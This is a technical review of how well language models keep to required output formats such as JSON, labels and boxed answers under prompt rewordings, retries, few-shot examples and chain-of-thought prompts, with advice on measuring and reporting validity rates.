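Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, ran each of their prompts three times on 4,000 short news texts. Eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had to return a JSON object with a category, a supporting quotation and three key phrases. With the original prompt, a program could extract a JSON object from 98.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. If failures had been independent across runs, about 95.9% of the texts (0.986³) would have produced JSON in all three runs, but 98.4% did. For Llama-3-8B, the expected share was 84.9% and the actual share was 89.8%.

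The failures therefore tended to occur on the same texts each time, partly because the researchers used a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's output vary less. Because failures repeat, a developer who resends a failed request unchanged will often get another failure, and an evaluator learns much less from three runs on 4,000 texts than from one run on 12,000.

### Rewording the prompt

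Maiti and Chowdhury also wrote three rewordings of their prompt, which they intended to have the same meaning. These mattered far more than repeating a run:

| Share of answers with extractable JSON | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% |

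Qwen chose the same category as before for at least 94% of the texts under every rewording, so almost all the damage was to the format.

Some of Qwen's drop may come from a missing instruction. In the paper's appendix, the original prompt and rewording 2 state that the key phrases must be a list, but rewordings 1 and 3, the only two Qwen failed on, leave out the word "list". In the failure that the paper prints, Qwen wrote the phrases one after another without the square brackets that JSON requires around a list. This doesn't explain Llama's results, because Llama failed on rewording 2 and did well on rewording 3.

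Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found a similar problem with simpler formats. They took 150 questions, wrote five variants of each, and gave them to five compact models from 2025 at temperature zero. Some prompts asked for only a label or the letter of a choice. In about 22% of the replies to variants of these prompts, the correct label appeared somewhere in the text. Liu and Meng describe the other 78% or so as falling outside the set of allowed answers altogether, often as conversational prose. Task type predicted these failures better than model choice did.

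The 78% is hard to compare with a format validity rate. The two shares add up to 100%, with no separate share for replies that gave an allowed but wrong label, so the 78% may include some of those replies. The comparison also depends on whether every variant still asked for a bare label, since a full sentence is a natural reply to a question that doesn't.

An average over wordings can hide failures like Qwen's. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a stricter measure, counting a factual question only if the model answers every paraphrase of it correctly. An evaluator can likewise count the inputs that get a validly formatted answer under every wording. Qwen averaged 65% over the four prompts, but it produced extractable JSON under all four for at most 30.3% of the texts.

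### Retries and chains of calls

Many programs retry after an invalid answer, so the success rate after retries can be much higher than the first-attempt rate. In Verma's pipeline, 75.7% of 2,896 first attempts were valid. After up to three retries, the figure was 99.1%, and 97.4% of the three-step runs finished.

These figures all describe the same models and questions, so a report has to specify which one it gives. It should also give the number of attempts per finished run. Claude Haiku 4.5 finished 85.5% of its runs but used 9.36 attempts per finished run, compared with a minimum of three.

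The effect of retries can't be calculated reliably from the first-attempt rate alone. If each attempt failed independently 24.3% of the time, all four attempts would fail in 0.35% of cases, but 25 of the 2,896 cases (0.86%) ended without a valid answer, nearly all of them Haiku's. For Haiku alone, the same calculation underestimates success. None of Haiku's first attempts were valid, so the predicted success rate is zero, yet most of its retries ended in a valid answer.

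Failures also add up when a task needs many calls. If each call produces a valid answer with probability V, and failures are independent, a chain of k calls succeeds with probability Vᵏ. At V = 0.98, a chain of 20 calls succeeds about 67% of the time. For those 20 calls to succeed 95% of the time, V has to be about 0.997.

The share of chains that succeed depends heavily on whether failures are independent. If the same 2% of messages fail at every step, 98% of chains succeed. If no chain contains more than one failure, only 60% succeed. An evaluator interested in chains should therefore run whole chains and count how many finish. One independent retry per call would raise the 67% to about 99%, but the repeated failures above show that a retry is often not independent of the first attempt.

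### How certain the figure is

A validity rate from a test is an estimate. Suppose 196 of 200 answers are valid, so V is 0.98. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, runs from 95.0% to 99.2%. For a chain of 20 independent calls, that range widens to a success rate anywhere from 36% to 85%.

A model can have a nonzero failure rate and still produce no failures in a test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n. After 100 valid answers out of 100, the failure rate could still be about 3%, and a chain of 20 calls could fail 45% of the time.

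All of this assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to repeated questions rarely are. Suppose the clinic runs 50 messages ten times each, and verdicts on the same message have a correlation of 0.5. A common formula for the effective sample size divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per message and ρ is the correlation. The 500 answers then provide about as much information as 91 independent ones.

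In Verma's study, Claude Opus 4.8 used no code fences in 265 attempts, which suggests a fence rate of at most 1.1%. But those attempts covered only 80 different questions. If answers to the same question always had the same form, the limit would be 3.7%.

Several items in one request can also fail together. In *Instruction Capacity* (2026), models had to make many replacements per request in a text with numbered lines. GPT-4o mini lost the line structure or stopped early in 995 of 2,958 requests, and every replacement after that point counted as a failure. A confidence interval that treated the replacements as independent trials would therefore be far too narrow.

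Verma handles repeated questions with a clustered bootstrap. The program randomly draws as many questions as the original set contains, with replacement, and keeps every run and retry of each one. It then calculates the failure rate. It does this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If every answer passed or every answer failed, each repetition gives the same rate and the interval isn't useful, so Verma reports none.

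Clustering usually widens an interval, but retries can narrow it. Haiku failed on 66.1% of its 1,329 attempts. Treating these attempts as independent gives an interval from 63.5% to 68.6%, while Verma's is narrower, from 64.9% to 67.3%. Every failure leads to another attempt, so a question with more failures also has more attempts, and the ratio of failures to attempts varies less than either count.

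A confidence interval doesn't correct for a poorly chosen average. Including Haiku raised Verma's pooled failure rate from 9.3% to 28.2%, while the plain average of the nine models' rates was 16.7%. Haiku weighs heavily in the pooled figure because it ran more often than the other models and its failures produced many retries. For a developer choosing one model, only that model's own rate is useful.

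### What an evaluation should report

The most useful figures to publish are the counts of answers that were valid and correct, valid and wrong, and invalid. Readers can then calculate any of the rates above and decide how to treat the invalid answers. If more than a handful of answers are invalid, the evaluator should read a random sample of the invalid ones and report how many contained the right content.

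Evaluators should report counts separately for each model and type of answer, and keep first attempts apart from retries. If the system makes several calls per task, the share of tasks that finish matters more than the validity rate per call. For each interval, evaluators should report how many different questions it is based on and whether they resampled questions or single answers.

The evaluator should also publish the schema, the checker's code, the exact prompts, settings such as the temperature and token limit, and the exact model version if the provider reveals it. They should test at least a few prompt wordings and report the worst result as well as the average. Providers revealed the exact version for only three of Verma's nine models, and the same request to one of the other six may later reach a different model.

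## What examples in the prompt do to validity

Before asking what examples add, it helps to know how well models do without them.

### What a written schema achieves on its own

Verma's baseline prompts contained a schema but no solved questions, and about nine in ten attempts by models other than Claude Haiku 4.5 were valid. Validity is higher on simpler forms. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) gave models 2,417 multi-step questions and required them to return a JSON object showing which steps depend on which. In the first task, the models received the steps with their answers and added only the links. In the second they also had to answer each step, and in the third they had to work out the steps themselves.

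| Answers that met the schema | Links only | Links and answers | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These high figures can't be credited to the written schema alone, because every prompt also showed a filled-in template, and the researchers switched on JSON mode, which makes the output parse as JSON, wherever the software supported it. In the links-only task, they also retried incomplete answers. Still, with this much help, a small model from 2024 can fill in a simple form almost every time.

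A complete schema can still leave a decision open. Verma's prompt did not explain how to handle a name that starts with a digit, such as the street address that became the invalid `888_7th_avenue` but could have been `building_888_7th_avenue`. The prompt also omitted a rule about the identifiers that support the final answer, so a model could learn of it only from the error message after a failure.

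### How an example conveys a format

A language model produces each token based on all the text before it. In the clinic's few-shot prompt, an opening curly bracket follows "Output:" in both examples, so a bracket is the likely continuation after the third "Output:", and a code fence or a friendly opening line is less likely. Both examples also stop at the closing bracket, which shows the model where to end. Chat models often receive the examples as earlier turns of a conversation, in which the assistant appears to have already replied with two bare objects.

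An example can specify details that the instructions leave out. When Maiti and Chowdhury's rewordings omitted the word "list", Qwen2.5-7B left out the square brackets around its key phrases. One example with the brackets would probably have prevented this, although they did not try it.

Examples are much worse at conveying limits. Both reasons in the clinic's examples happen to be 32 characters long. This shows that a short reason is acceptable, but not that the maximum is 80 characters. The examples also use "low" and "medium" but never "high". The clinic still needs written instructions for the maximum length and the full set of allowed values.

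Researchers noticed early on that examples convey format. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model worked examples of multiple-choice commonsense questions and tested it on mathematics. The examples produced a large part of the possible gain on multiple-choice algebra, where the answer is also a letter, but only a small part on arithmetic problems that need a number. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a related 2022 study by Min and colleagues as finding that examples mainly convey what inputs and answers typically look like, rather than what they mean. It adds that the 2022 study covered only classification tasks.

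### Ninety-five models on clinical text

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu et al., 2025) is the largest direct comparison of zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts. It tested 95 models on 87 tasks (138,472 test items) with real clinical text in nine languages, such as sorting patients by urgency, finding drug side effects in notes and assigning billing codes. Models had to answer in plain text instead of JSON, for example with a label for classification tasks or a line such as "Entity: ..., Type: ..., Status: ..." for extraction tasks. The researchers wrote a separate script for each task to extract the answers, and counted an answer as invalid if it did not follow the format.

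The zero-shot prompt told the model to return its answer in the required format without any explanation. The few-shot prompt used the same words and added five solved examples picked at random from outside the test set. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for step-by-step analysis before the result and contained no examples.

With the zero-shot prompt, 88 of the 95 models gave valid answers more than 80% of the time. The five examples raised validity for 81 models and brought the number above 80% to 91. With the chain-of-thought prompt, validity fell for 62 models. These are the average rates over all tasks for some of them:

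| Model | Zero-shot | Five examples | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary models* | | | |
| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.4% | 99.9% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4% | 98.5% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 62.6% | 95.1% | 58.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 90.6% | 92.7% | 24.4% |
| *Reasoning models* | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
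| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.7% | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.5% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 88.3% | 66.9% | 83.8% |

Examples helped the weakest models most. With five examples, Llama-3.2-1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, produced valid answers slightly more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash did without any. The strong models gained much less, but their gains can still matter in practice. GPT-4o's invalid answers fell from 8 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, which would leave the clinic with a quarter as many failures to handle.

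Validity fell for the other 14 models when they received examples. Seven of these were reasoning models, including the two with the largest falls, Phi-4-mini-reasoning and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. But validity rose for every Qwen3 model with thinking on, so knowing that a model reasons is not enough to predict the effect. Most of the seven non-reasoning models whose validity fell were older, such as the three Llama 2 chat models.

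DeepSeek-R1's validity rate barely changed, falling 0.3 points with examples and 0.4 points with the chain-of-thought prompt. Wu and colleagues used one random set of five examples per task, and another set could easily have reversed a difference this small.

The effect of the chain-of-thought prompt varied much more. BioMistral-7B lost 66 points, while Llama-3.1-8B gained almost 8. Because this prompt had no examples, the results don't show whether examples of reasoning followed by a correctly formatted answer would have prevented the drops.

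### How much of the gain in score is a gain in validity

The five examples also raised the overall score of 91 of the 95 models. This score runs from 0 to 100 and averages each task's main measure, such as accuracy for classification. It can rise because a model's answers are better or because more of them are readable.

Wu and colleagues replaced invalid answers with a random label in tasks with a fixed set of labels, and treated them as empty in other tasks. A model that never followed the format would still score about 50% on yes/no questions, so these scores understate how much invalid answers hurt performance in classification.

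For the strongest models, improved validity can explain very little of the gain from examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 11.7 points, from 43.8 to 55.5, but only 0.6% of its zero-shot answers were invalid. Even if the examples had turned all of these into perfect answers, they would have added only about 0.6 points. DeepSeek-R1 gained 7.2 points although its validity fell slightly.

Validity could account for much more of the gain in weak models. Llama-3.2-1B also gained 11.7 points, from 12.7 to 24.4. Only 62.6% of its zero-shot answers were valid. If the invalid ones had earned nothing, the valid ones would have averaged 20.3 (12.7 / 0.626). At that average, the higher validity rate of 95.1% would have given a score of 19.3, so better formatting could explain 6.6 of the 11.7 points. The same calculation for Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, gives 10.0 of 18.9 points. Both estimates are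 probably somewhat high, because the random labels did earn some points. They also assume that the newly valid answers were as good as the earlier valid ones.

Much of the remaining gain may still come from learning the dataset's conventions. Examples helped particularly with extraction tasks, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the examples clarified the detailed definitions and criteria. If a note mentions "severe chest pain", a model could extract the whole phrase or just "chest pain". Both answers would be valid, but only one would match the reference, and an example shows which one the annotators preferred. A higher score may therefore reflect closer adherence to these conventions as well as a better understanding of the note.

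### Mathematics: the answer's place matters more than the reasoning

Cheng and colleagues asked whether worked examples still help recent models reason. They tested instruction-tuned open models, including Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and on 5,000 harder competition problems from the MATH dataset. Every prompt used chain-of-thought, asking the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The few-shot prompts differed only in adding up to eight examples with written-out reasoning.

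On GSM8K, the zero-shot prompt scored higher than all the few-shot prompts after Cheng and colleagues corrected how answers were extracted. Before the correction, the few-shot prompts had consistently scored higher. The scoring programs in two widely used evaluation packages, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, took the last number in the response as the answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in a box, as instructed, and the programs sometimes marked a correct response as wrong. Cheng and colleagues changed the program to extract the number in the box instead.

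That comparison favoured the zero-shot prompt, because the few-shot scores still came from the old program. Cheng and colleagues then applied the corrected scoring to every condition and tried several ways of choosing the examples, such as picking those most similar to the question or with the most complex reasoning. In most cases the few-shot prompts did no better than the zero-shot prompt, and sometimes they did worse. Where they did better on GSM8K, the gain was around 0.2 percentage points.

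To find out which part of an example had raised the original scores, they replaced more and more of it with "xxx":

1. the question
2. the question and the reasoning, leaving the closing phrase "So the answer is ..."
3. the question, the reasoning and the closing phrase

The score under the old program fell at each step. Examples still helped when only the closing phrase was left, although they then contained no mathematics. The score returned to the zero-shot level when everything was masked. The closing phrase evidently led models to finish in a way the program could read. The reasoning also contributed, perhaps because it showed the layout of a complete response.

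In a second test, they damaged the examples given to three Qwen2.5 models by replacing half of the words, shuffling all of them, or replacing every word with "XXX". In most settings this made little difference to accuracy. The largest model did as well with half the words replaced as with intact examples, and sometimes slightly better.

Masking the examples lowered the score in one test and hardly affected it in the other, probably because the tests were scored differently. The first test used the old program, which gave higher scores to outputs with a particular ending, whereas Cheng and colleagues had corrected the scoring before they examined reasoning ability. Damage to an example matters much more when the score depends on where the answer appears than when the program can find the answer regardless.

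Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the content of the examples. Their attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives to each part of the prompt, are consistent with this, but the maps come from a single model, and the most detailed ones cover a single question.

Models probably don't ignore the examples entirely. Llama-3.1-8B made almost the same number of errors on GSM8K with and without examples (182 and 183), but only 91 questions were wrong both times. The examples therefore changed whether its answer was right on 183 of the 1,319 questions. Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max also generally worked better than the traditional ones, and in a few settings they beat the zero-shot prompt.

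Weaker models did learn something from the reasoning. Llama-3.2-1B and two older models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, were considerably more accurate with examples even under the corrected scoring. For models like these, a few-shot prompt can improve the answer as well as its format.

In the clinical results, however, examples raised the scores of even the strongest models. This is probably because a clinical dataset has its own labels and annotation habits, which can't be inferred in advance, whereas an arithmetic problem has one right number and the only convention to learn is where to write it.

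### Copying too much from an example

An example shows both a format and specific content, and a model may copy both. Liu and colleagues measured this in their links-only task. Their template, like the small object in Verma's "few-shot" prompt, showed a filled-in answer without a solved question. The template's only link went from step q1 to step q2, so nothing led to the final step, q_final.

This contradicted the written rules, which required a path from every step to the final one. The prompt even warned the model not to copy the template's pattern of links. Two small models often copied it anyway. The researchers then changed only the template and ran the task again:

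| Steps not all connected to the final one | Original template | Complete chain with neutral names | Blank placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4% | 4.2% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 1.3% | 28.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The second template used the names qA and qB, which did not occur in the actual questions, and linked them through to q_final. This nearly eliminated the problem, and the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers with exactly the right links rose from 38.7% to 79.1%.

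A schema check would have missed all of this. With the original template, at least 99.8% of both small models' answers met the schema, because a link from q1 to q2 is valid JSON with the right fields. The clinic could have the same problem if its template always contained the value "low" and a model copied it.

Removing the content altogether still caused failures. The third template replaced the names with placeholders in angle brackets and gave no hint of how to connect the steps. Many of the small models' answers were again disconnected. Llama-3.1-8B's schema validity fell from 100% to 72.9%, while the other three models stayed at or above 99.8%.

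The best template was a complete answer that obeyed the rules. A developer can test an example before using it by running it through the same checker as the model's answers. The checker needs to cover the rules that link fields, since the original template would have passed a test of fields and types alone.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Even a valid, correct example can make the answers worse. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave models 32 examples of sentences labelled "positive" or "negative". They then replaced some of the sentences with negated versions, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", which is negative, and changed the labels to match.

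When they replaced all 32 examples in this way, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, not far above guessing, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing examples with irrelevant facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", lowered accuracy much less, so the models had not just lost track of the task. Qiu and colleagues think the negated examples made reversing the meaning look like part of the rule, which the models then applied to sentences without negation. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models were almost unaffected.

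Qiu and colleagues report accuracy without separating invalid answers from valid but wrong ones. The prompt told the models to output only "positive" or "negative", and every example had one of these labels, so most of the extra errors were probably valid but wrong answers.

The position of the altered examples also mattered, but its effect varied by model. With 28 of the 32 examples altered, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when the altered ones came last and 72.9% when they were scattered at random. Llama-3.1-8B did worst, at 85.2%, when they came first.

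Even unaltered examples occasionally lower accuracy. On the hardest level of a logic test, adding eight unaltered examples reduced Gemma-4-31B's accuracy from 87.3% to 85.9% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 73.3% to 71.5%. These drops are small, and the other six models in the main comparison improved, Llama-3.1-70B by almost 17 percentage points.

An evaluator who adds examples to fix a format should therefore remeasure both the validity rate and the accuracy among valid answers. The clinic's examples, for instance, should resemble the messages patients send. If they all came from one unusual group of patients, a small model might return a valid object every time and still misjudge the urgency of everyone else's messages.

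## What step-by-step reasoning does to validity

When Wu and colleagues switched to a chain-of-thought prompt in their clinical comparison, validity fell for 62 of the 95 models. Reasoning adds text that a program built to parse a single JSON object can't use. The harm depends largely on where the model puts the reasoning.

### Three places for the reasoning

The clinic's model can reason in prose before the object:

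```
Chest tightness that gets worse with effort can come from the heart.
It began this morning, so somebody should see the patient today.
{"urgency": "high", "reason": "Chest tightness since this morning, worse on exertion"}
```

It can reason in an extra field inside the object:

```
{"analysis": "Tightness since this morning, worse on the stairs. Pain that grows with effort can come from the heart.",
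 "urgency": "high",
 "reason": "Chest tightness since this morning, worse on exertion"}
```

A reasoning model can also do this work in a separate trace, which leaves only the answer in the text block:

```
{"urgency": "high", "reason": "Chest tightness since this morning, worse on exertion"}
```

A strict checker that reads the whole text rejects the first answer at its first letter. It accepts the other two, because the clinic's schema permits extra fields.

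The clinic's chain-of-thought prompt asked for the object on the last line, so a fairer strict checker would test only that line. An output would still fail if the model put the object in a code fence, because the last line would be three backticks, or spread it over several lines, because the last line would be a closing bracket. The model may also end with "so I would treat this as high urgency" and never write an object, leaving its answer in the prose. If it revises its answer while reasoning, it may write a draft object before the final one, so taking the last complete object is usually safer than taking the first.

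A reasoning field moves the trouble inside the JSON. A quotation mark ends a text value, so a model that quotes the patient has to put a backslash before each mark. Here it did not:

```
{"analysis": "The patient says it "gets worse on the stairs", which
```

The value ends after "says it", and the parser fails at the next letter. An unescaped line break inside the value also makes the object invalid. Longer reasoning creates more chances for either mistake, and one mistake loses the whole record, even if the urgency is correct. The clinic can't avoid this by having the model reason in the existing "reason" field, because few chains of thought fit within its 80-character limit.

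The limit on output tokens can cut off all three kinds of answer. The prose stops before the object begins, the object never closes, or the trace uses up the tokens and leaves the text block empty. A checker records each of these as invalid JSON, although the model might have answered well with a higher limit. Evaluators should count replies that hit the limit separately, since the remedy is to raise the limit rather than improve the prompt.

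### Why the reasoning field has to come first

If the "analysis" field comes after "urgency", it can't inform the choice of urgency. The clinic's existing "reason" field has the same problem. A schema check won't detect this, because field order has no meaning in JSON.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on joining the last letters of several words, a task that is much easier one word at a time. The response format had a "reason" field and an "answer" field, but JSON mode did not fix their order. Every JSON-mode response put "answer" first, so the model answered before reasoning. It did much worse than when the prompt merely requested JSON. At least part of the drop in performance therefore came from the missing reasoning rather than from JSON itself.

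A model can still give a wrong answer when the reasoning field comes first. Another of their examples concerns a worker who earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for five hours of overtime. In ordinary text, GPT-3.5 Turbo calculated the correct total, $460. In JSON, its reasoning field came first but only described the steps ("Calculate the earnings for the first 40 hours") without giving any results, and its answer was 490. Developers who add a reasoning field should therefore check that models work through the problem in it.

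Tam and colleagues changed more than the order of the fields, so their comparison can't show how large the effect of order is. Wei and colleagues isolated that effect better in an earlier test, where reasoning placed after the answer did about as well as no reasoning. It has since become easier to make sure the reasoning comes before the answer, because software that enforces a full schema can set the order of the fields, and a reasoning model finishes its trace before it writes any field.

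Tam and colleagues also measured how often the output failed to parse. Claude 3 Haiku's JSON failed on 60.1% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems but on only 0.1% of a set of medical diagnosis questions. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 22.8% and 1.6%. Arithmetic needs more written working, so broken text fields are a plausible cause of the difference, though the rates alone don't confirm this. Scores improved when a second prompt had Claude 3 Haiku repair the faulty output, so some of the rejected answers had been right.

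### Accuracy lost in the scoring

A large drop in accuracy under a chain-of-thought prompt can come entirely from the scoring program. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found such a case in their own work. They gave five small open models 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Four of their five prompts led to a short answer. In the fifth, they told the model to think step by step and then give the letter of the correct answer on the last line.

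Mean accuracy was 0.796 over the four short-answer prompts and 0.142 with the chain-of-thought prompt. Guessing among four options would score 0.25, so a lack of science knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the chain-of-thought score.

The program counted a response as correct only if the response, or its last non-empty line, began with the right letter. The models typically opened with a word such as "Let" or "First" and finished with a sentence that had the letter somewhere in the middle. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore tried two repairs on the stored responses. The first was a program that searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is B" and, if it found none, for a single letter near the end. For the second, they added "Final answer:" to each response and had the model generate one more token, which could only be A, B, C or D.

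| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | Short-answer prompts | Chain-of-thought, original scoring | Chain-of-thought, phrase search | Chain-of-thought, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.751 | 0.098 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.842 | 0.180 | 0.848 | 0.862 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.705 | 0.198 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.783 | 0.128 | 0.748 | 0.766 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.897 | 0.104 | 0.710 | 0.896 |
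| Mean | 0.796 | 0.142 | 0.755 | 0.808 |

The phrase search recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy without changing the responses. The forced letter recovered 102.0%, but it measures something slightly different. It produces an answer even when the reasoning stopped halfway, and some of those answers will be lucky guesses. The 0.808 is the models' accuracy when forced to choose a letter, not how often they had already written a readable answer.

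The two repairs give different results only for Qwen-2.5-7B. Some of its responses kept repeating a letter ("B. B. B...") or hit the 256-token limit, and the phrase search then picked up an early letter that was not the model's conclusion.

Karmakar and Chatterjee report a third scoring rule, under which the five models scored between 0.472 and 0.712. These scores are 5.9% to 43.0% lower than on the short-answer prompts under the same rule. The drop may not be a real loss, because this rule also has a weakness. It accepts the first character of the response if that character is a valid option, so a response that opens with "Based on" would count as an answer of B. The other two results make it unlikely that the models knew much less science when they reasoned.

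Whether the format got worse depends on who or what uses the answer. A last line such as "The correct answer is B" arguably does what the prompt requested, and a human reader would accept it, but a program that requires a bare letter can't use it. For that program, validity fell even though accuracy hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch on GSM8K, where scoring programs failed to detect answers in boxes.

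The token limit may explain another odd result in the paper. On SST-2, which tests whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an accuracy gap of 0.916 between its best and worst short-answer prompts. Its worst accuracy was therefore at most 0.084, while guessing would give about 0.5. Karmakar and Chatterjee count this gap as sensitivity to the prompt. But the short-answer prompts allowed only 32 tokens, and a reasoning model would often reach that limit before giving an answer, so many of the responses marked wrong probably contained no answer.

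The wording of one request can also make a model break the required format when it answers the next. After each answer, Karmakar and Chatterjee had the model state its confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1, with no other text. They varied the wording of the original question but not of this second request. A program could read Mistral-7B's confidence for only 0.2% of the SST-2 sentences and 0.6% of a set of news items under one wording, but for 98.8% and 99.4% under another. Averaging over the four short-answer wordings and all five datasets would give 60% to 70% and hide these failures.

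Each reply was limited to eight tokens, so a few introductory words could have pushed the number past the limit. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, the share of readable replies on SST-2 under the bad wording rose from 0.2% to 32.4%, still far too low to use.

### Missing boxes on MATH

Mathematics prompts often tell the model to show its working and put the final answer in a box. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, used such a prompt on 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset and sampled 64 responses to each. When the program failed to extract an answer, the box was almost always missing. Fewer than 0.1% of the responses had a box with contents the program could not interpret.

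| Share of responses | No boxed answer | Boxed and wrong | Boxed and correct | Accuracy among boxed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.7% | 25.2% | 47.0% | 65.1% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 4.9% | 29.3% | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6% | 7.7% | 89.8% | 92.1% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model but had different later training. Tülu leads by 18.8 percentage points when a missing box counts as wrong, and by about 4 when only boxed answers count. The smaller gap may compare the models on different questions, because it leaves out each model's invalid answers. Some boxes may be missing because a long solution could exceed the 1,024-token limit and be cut off before the final answer.

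Qian and He measure irrational reasoning by the gap between a model's accuracy and a perfect score, which they call "rational value risk". For Llama-3.1-8B this risk was 0.530 on MATH, and responses without a boxed answer account for more than half of it. Some of those responses may well contain sound reasoning and a correct result that the scoring program did not detect.

Another of their experiments shows that a simple prompt change can prevent this. To study the effect of reasoning length, they supplied the words "Final answer:" and the opening of a box, so the model only had to fill in the box. On MATH, between 0.9% and 3.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were then unreadable at every length they tried.

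On MathArena, a set of recent competition problems, the share of Tülu-3-8B's answers that were unreadable rose from 0.0% with no reasoning to 59.1% with 256 tokens of reasoning, then fell to 0.5% with 2,048. Perhaps the model, interrupted in the middle of a long solution, continued it instead of finishing the boxed answer.

On GSM8K, the same researchers requested the final number on its own line after four hash signs. Llama-3.1-8B did this in 1.6% of its responses. As a fallback, their program accepted a number introduced by a phrase such as "the answer is" or, failing that, the last number in the text. It found a number in more than 99.9% of Llama's responses. Llama's format validity would therefore have been below 2% under a strict checker, but was near 100% under the lenient one. On MATH, where there was no such fallback, loose formatting invalidated more than a quarter of the model's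 responses.

### Valid answers under four prompts

More recent models rarely fail to follow a format as simple as a single label. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, using 7,639 questions, in English and Chinese, about how much a person in a story was responsible or to blame for what happened. The models had to answer "high", "medium", "low" or "no", in a box.

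The study compared four prompts, none with solved examples. With the direct prompt, the model had to leave any reasoning out of its answer. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it had to give a step-by-step analysis. With the self-reflection prompt, it had to give a first answer, review it and then give a final one. With the theory-guided prompt, it had to start by analysing five listed factors, such as intention and foreknowledge.

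Overall, 98.5% of the answers were valid. These are the rates for some of the models on the questions about responsibility:

| Valid answers | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Self-reflection | Theory-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 100.0% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 99.9% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 89.5% |
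| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 95.8% | 97.3% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 87.8% | 86.3% | 91.9% |
| InternLM2.5-1.8B | 100.0% | 91.4% | 89.5% | 90.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiMo-v2.5 also had 100.0% validity under every prompt. Most of the serious losses were in small open models from 2024, which followed the format well unless they had to reason first. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, by contrast, did worst when prompted not to reason.

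Yu and colleagues calculated accuracy from the valid answers only, which can make a drop in accuracy look like a gain. On the responsibility questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy among valid answers rose from 36.1% with the direct prompt to 39.9% with chain-of-thought. But 12.2% of its chain-of-thought answers were invalid, so strict accuracy, which counts invalid answers as wrong, fell from 36.1% to 35.0%. On the blame questions, only 2.0% of its answers were invalid, and strict accuracy rose from 30.2% to 35.5%. The same model and prompt therefore gave opposite results on two closely related tasks, mainly because validity differed.

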